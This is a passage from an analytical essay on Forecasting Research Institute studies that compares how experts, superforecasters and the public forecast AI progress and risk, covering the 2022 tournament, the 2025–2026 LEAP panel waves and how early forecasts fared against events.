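Group medians were about one standard deviation more accurate than individuals, because guesses that are too high and too low partly cancel out. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the "no change" rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation. Taking a median also does not correct an error that most of the group shares, as happened on the AI questions.

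The "educated public participants" did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, about the distance between the middle of a group and its 3rd percentile. They were probably drawn from the 912 graduates FRI surveyed alongside the tournament. FRI does not specify in its summary which of the 38 questions they answered, and this affects how to interpret the gap. On questions about very unlikely events, nearly all the tournament participants would have given tiny probabilities, so their scores would have been very close. A member of the public who answered 10% would then fall many standard deviations below them, even though the Brier score barely penalises such a forecast. The gap is too large to dismiss, but some of it may come from unfamiliarity with small percentages.

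This result for the public also looks worse than the one from ForecastBench, where the public's median forecast came fairly close to the superforecasters'. A median is less affected by the wild guesses that worsen individual scores, and ForecastBench participants could see market prices on many questions.

### The AI questions

Four of the resolved questions were about AI's performance on difficult tests. Three of these covered MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam spanning dozens of academic subjects; and QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages. The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

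| Outcome | Probability given by superforecasters | Probability given by experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four errors went in the same direction, which counts against the forecasters, though some of the errors are not bad individually. Events with a 25% chance happen a quarter of the time, and the experts' 43.5% for QuALITY was close to even odds. The Olympiad result surprised both groups.

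How strongly the results favour the experts depends on how independent the four outcomes were. If they were fully independent, multiplying the probabilities would make the experts' forecasts about 65 times better supported than the superforecasters'. But all four had a common cause, faster progress in language models. If they count as a single event, the ratio is closer to 2.5, which is the experts' average probability divided by the superforecasters'. The right ratio is somewhere between these figures, probably towards the lower end.

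The pattern has continued. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less.

### Why accuracy did not settle the argument about 2100

FRI checked whether the most accurate forecasters shared a view about extinction, which would have been a reason to favour that view. The correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

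Because the correlation is near zero, this accuracy score does not show whether the optimists or the pessimists are closer to right about 2100. One group could still be more accurate, and the score might fail to reflect that for several reasons. Much of the score rewarded people for expecting slow change, which is sensible for the price of hydrogen but not much help in forecasting a technology that does not yet exist. The score also combined different subjects, so someone who was right about AI and wrong about climate could end up in the middle.

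With only 38 questions, luck also affects accuracy scores. If the true correlation between forecasting skill and risk estimates were 0.3, but only a quarter of the variation in accuracy scores reflected lasting skill, the observed correlation would be about 0.15 (0.3 multiplied by the square root of 0.25). In a sample of 169 people, chance alone produces a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in twenty, so the tournament could easily have missed a real but modest link.

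The AI questions are more relevant to the dispute about AI, and the more worried group did better on them. That is some reason to move towards the experts' view of how fast AI will advance. It is a weaker reason to accept their forecast of extinction, because even when FRI asked superforecasters to assume that very capable AI would arrive, they gave a much lower probability of extinction than the experts did.

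More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligent machines, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. FRI also plans to check whether people who forecast accurately five to eight years ahead have different views on extinction from those who don't.

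## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2025 and 2026

The 2022 tournament ended just before ChatGPT appeared. In June 2025 FRI started a larger, repeatable survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). About once a month, FRI asks the same people five or six forecasting questions about AI, and it plans to continue for at least three years. It repeats some questions to see whose views have changed.

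### Who is on the panel

| Group | People | Pay per survey | Median time per survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 339 | $166.67 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 60 | $83.33 | 90 minutes |
| Public | 1,400 | $8 | 29 minutes |

Murphy and colleagues report these figures for the first three surveys, or "waves". Superforecasters spent twice as long on each survey as experts and received half the pay. FRI also gives prizes for accuracy and well-argued explanations.

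The experts include 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. FRI compiled its invitation lists from highly cited authors, papers at leading conferences, and the staff of AI companies and think tanks. Fewer than one in ten of the about 4,000 people on the lists took part.

Few of the invited experts took part, so the results could be skewed if those who responded differed from those who didn't. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. FRI's definition of such ties is broad and includes anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or catastrophic risk. Employees of leading AI labs were under-represented, at 8% of respondents and 18% of invitees. Reweighting the responses to bring these shares to 12% and 16% barely changed FRI's main findings. So effective altruists do not drive LEAP's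 results, as critics suspected they did in the 2022 tournament. But traits that FRI didn't measure, such as how exciting someone finds AI, could still affect the results.

For the public sample, FRI first invited about 2,600 people who had worked hard on its earlier projects, some of which lasted several weeks. It then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people whose education ended with high school. FRI reweights the answers to match the US population by age, gender, ethnicity, income, education and party, but most people in the sample have far more forecasting practice than the average American.

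### The public expected slower progress

In the first three waves, FRI could compare experts with the public on 68 forecasts where a higher or lower number clearly meant faster AI progress. The public expected less progress than experts in 71% of them and more in 21%. In the remaining 9%, the difference was not statistically significant. The 68 forecasts come from only 14 questions, because FRI counts each date and each point in a person's range of estimates separately. FRI ran these comparisons on unweighted answers, so the results describe the volunteers, not the US population.

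The experts' median forecast was that generative AI would assist 18% of American working hours in 2030, and the public's was 10%. FRI had told all participants that the current share was about 2%, but a later version of the study behind that figure put the share at about 4%. Both groups might have given higher forecasts if they had seen the newer figure.

The groups' answers overlap a great deal. If you picked one expert and one member of the public at random, the expert would give the higher forecast for working hours about 65 times in 100. Across all the comparable forecasts, the expert would expect faster progress about 58 times in 100. (Both calculations ignore ties.)

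Experts and superforecasters were closer. The expert would expect faster progress in about 55 of 100 such pairs. Murphy and colleagues found no significant difference between them in 69% of forecasts, though small differences are hard to detect with only 60 superforecasters. Some differences were large. Experts expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the public expected 12% and superforecasters 8%. But superforecasters gave the highest forecast for drugs discovered with AI, expecting them to make up 45% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, compared with 25% for experts and 15% for the public.

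There is decent evidence that careless answers were not the main reason the public's forecasts were lower. Among members of the public who had accuracy scores from FRI's earlier studies, FRI found only weak correlations between accuracy and forecasts, and these ran in both directions. More accurate people tended to expect slower progress on self-driving cars, which would widen the gap with experts, but they also tended to expect more AI investment. However, a score from an earlier study doesn't measure how hard someone tried this time, and FRI had recruited most of the sample for being diligent.

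Technical knowledge doesn't obviously explain the gap either. If it did, computer scientists' forecasts should differ from those of economists and policy staff, who know less about how AI models work. But only 32 of 408 comparisons between types of expert were statistically significant, not far above the 20 or so expected by chance. However, the subgroups are small, and many of the economists FRI invited study AI.

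### A question about votes, reported as a probability

In the first wave, FRI described three scenarios for AI in 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI can write a prize-winning novel and compress years of research into days, weeks or months. FRI reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance, compared with 26% for the public, a rare case where the public seemed to expect faster progress than the experts.

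But FRI had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. Yarrow Bouchard spotted the problem, and titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained it in detail.

Suppose Ann thinks there is a 25% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to. The share she expects on average is 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%. Ben is certain that progress will be moderate, but he expects 30% of panelists to choose "rapid". Ann and Ben both answer 30%, even though they disagree about how likely rapid progress is.

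The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. FRI scores such questions by squared error, so Ann does best to answer 30%, her average. If it scored them by the distance between the answer and the result, she would do better to answer 10%, the share she thinks most likely.

FRI corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". Copies with the old wording still circulate, and even with the correction, it is unclear which question people thought they were answering. The scenarios ran to more than two pages, and titotal suspects that many respondents gave the probability of each scenario instead. At least one superforecaster said he had done so. FRI had already dropped a question about AI in schools because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways.

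Karger defended asking about the panel because FRI can check a vote in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". He added that the question separates a stubborn person's own view from what that person expects others to say. He also argued that the error has little effect on the report's main findings, which rest on many other questions. titotal accepted that last point but recommended asking for the probability directly and adding a separate question about the panel. That seems right, because one answer can't measure both someone's expectations of AI and their expectations of the panel.

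Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumes a lot, including household robots that can load a dishwasher. People who expected less progress had no lower option. They could still choose "slow", because FRI's question asked for the best match, but the scenarios may have made fast progress seem normal.

In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment makes a related complaint about a later wave, objecting that FRI's blog post left out important nuance from the full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in how people read those results.

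### Whose views moved by spring 2026

In the panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, FRI repeated a question from the first. Panelists gave probabilities for how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a scale from 5 to 10 devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 is comparable to agriculture. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives each group's average.

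| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | 0.39 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | 0.20 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters closed about half of their gap with experts, while the public fell further behind. The figures for experts and superforecasters come from the same 264 people both times, so their rise isn't due to a change in membership. They may have been responding to nine months of news about AI. But FRI also publishes each wave's results, so superforecasters could have seen the experts' forecasts and moved towards them. Individual forecasts moved in both directions, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by that much.

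FRI also asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks. METR measures this by recording how long skilled people need for each task, then finding the task length at which an AI model succeeds 80% of the time. The median forecast for reaching eight hours was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

Yet the groups gave similar forecasts for the end of 2026. The starting point in April was 1.5 hours, and superforecasters expected 3.5 hours by the end of the year, experts 3.4 and the public 3. The public's forecast implies a doubling in about eight months. At that pace, AI would reach eight hours around the end of 2027, ten years before the public's median date. Experts and superforecasters also gave later dates than their 2026 forecasts imply, but by much less. Many members of the public may expect progress to slow sharply, or they may not have checked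 that the number of hours they forecast was consistent with the year they gave.

### Harm and catastrophe

In the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, FRI asked how likely it was that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median forecasts of 35% for the public, 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters.

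When FRI asked for percentages in the tournament, superforecasters were the group least worried about AI extinction, but here they gave the highest figure. The two results are compatible, because a person can think an event that meets this threshold is likely and still think extinction is very unlikely. A bad software error in a power grid or a major cyberattack could meet the threshold, and 24 years is a long time for neither to happen. The public's forecast was the lowest of the three, so its habit of rounding small probabilities up can't explain its answer here.

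FRI also asked for conditional forecasts of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| AI catastrophe by | Experts' median if progress is slow | Experts' median if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if progress is rapid. FRI also calculated the share of the total risk that each expert attributed to AI. The median share was about two-thirds if progress is rapid and 30% if it is slow.

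In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12%, regardless of how fast AI progressed. An expert who thinks faster progress is more dangerous must give an overall probability no higher than their forecast for rapid progress, so the experts' overall median in 2026 would probably be below 10%. The difference from 2022 may not reflect a change in opinion, because the two groups are different. The 2022 figure came from about 30 AI specialists who had debated the subject for months, and many of the tournament's experts had links to effective altruism. LEAP's experts include economists and policy staff and answer a short monthly survey, and LEAP gives less weight to those with such links. To measure a change, FRI would have to ask the same people the same question twice, as it did with Silver's scale.

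There is even less evidence about the public's forecasts. FRI's summary of the ninth wave gives no public median for catastrophe, and its 2022 public survey is known for its figures on extinction, a much less likely outcome.

The tenth wave, in June and July 2026, was about the benefits of AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Superforecasters and the public also expected fewer deaths with rapid progress, but they expected the pace of AI to make less difference.

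### Early forecasts and what happened

On 8 May 2026, three days before the eighth wave closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results. The model managed tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes, already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and close to the medians of the experts and superforecasters. All three groups were probably too cautious, but their forecasts were so similar that the result is weak evidence of which group forecasts best.

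In the ninth wave, experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Experts put the chance at 25% by 2028. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. FRI decided that this didn't count, because the question covered only initial releases and both models were already out. A forecaster who correctly expected a government to step in soon therefore gets no credit for the order.

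In August and September 2025, FRI asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, the mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. FRI's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert forecasts of 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He wrote that he had found it "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model, according to *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026). The proof consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams,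 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs the next day. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another Millennium Prize Problem, on the Navier-Stokes equations for fluids.

AI has helped to solve a Millennium Prize Problem more than a year before the question's first date. It is less certain that the question will resolve as "yes" for 2027. For a "yes", FRI's criteria require a credible report from the Clay institute that a solution was found by AI, or by people who say they had substantial help from it. Most of a panel of five mathematicians must then agree that AI's part was original and important, and that people probably could not have produced it without AI.

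The Clay Institute has called the Riemann proof historic but is withholding the prize, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). Clay's rules require mathematicians to understand a proof and broadly accept it, and a computer check alone is not enough. FRI's criteria require a report of a solution and don't mention the prize, so Clay's praise might suffice. But Clay has arguably not yet reported a solution, because it is still waiting for mathematicians to understand the proof.

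Many forecasters who gave low probabilities had cited the institute's two-year wait between publication and a prize. If a proof counts only after that wait, neither proof can count by the end of 2027, though either could by 2030. These forecasters could therefore be right about 2027 even if they badly underestimated AI's mathematical ability.

The mathematicians could also judge AI's contribution either way. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports Alpöge's account that he guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The mathematicians would have to decide whether he, or anyone else, would probably have found that step without AI.

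Even a clear "yes" for 2027 would not show which group forecasts better, because all the groups' medians were near 10%, a forecast that would get a Brier score of 0.81. It would distinguish between individual experts, though. For 2030, a quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance, which would score 0.25 or better, and another quarter gave 10% or less, which would score 0.81 or worse.
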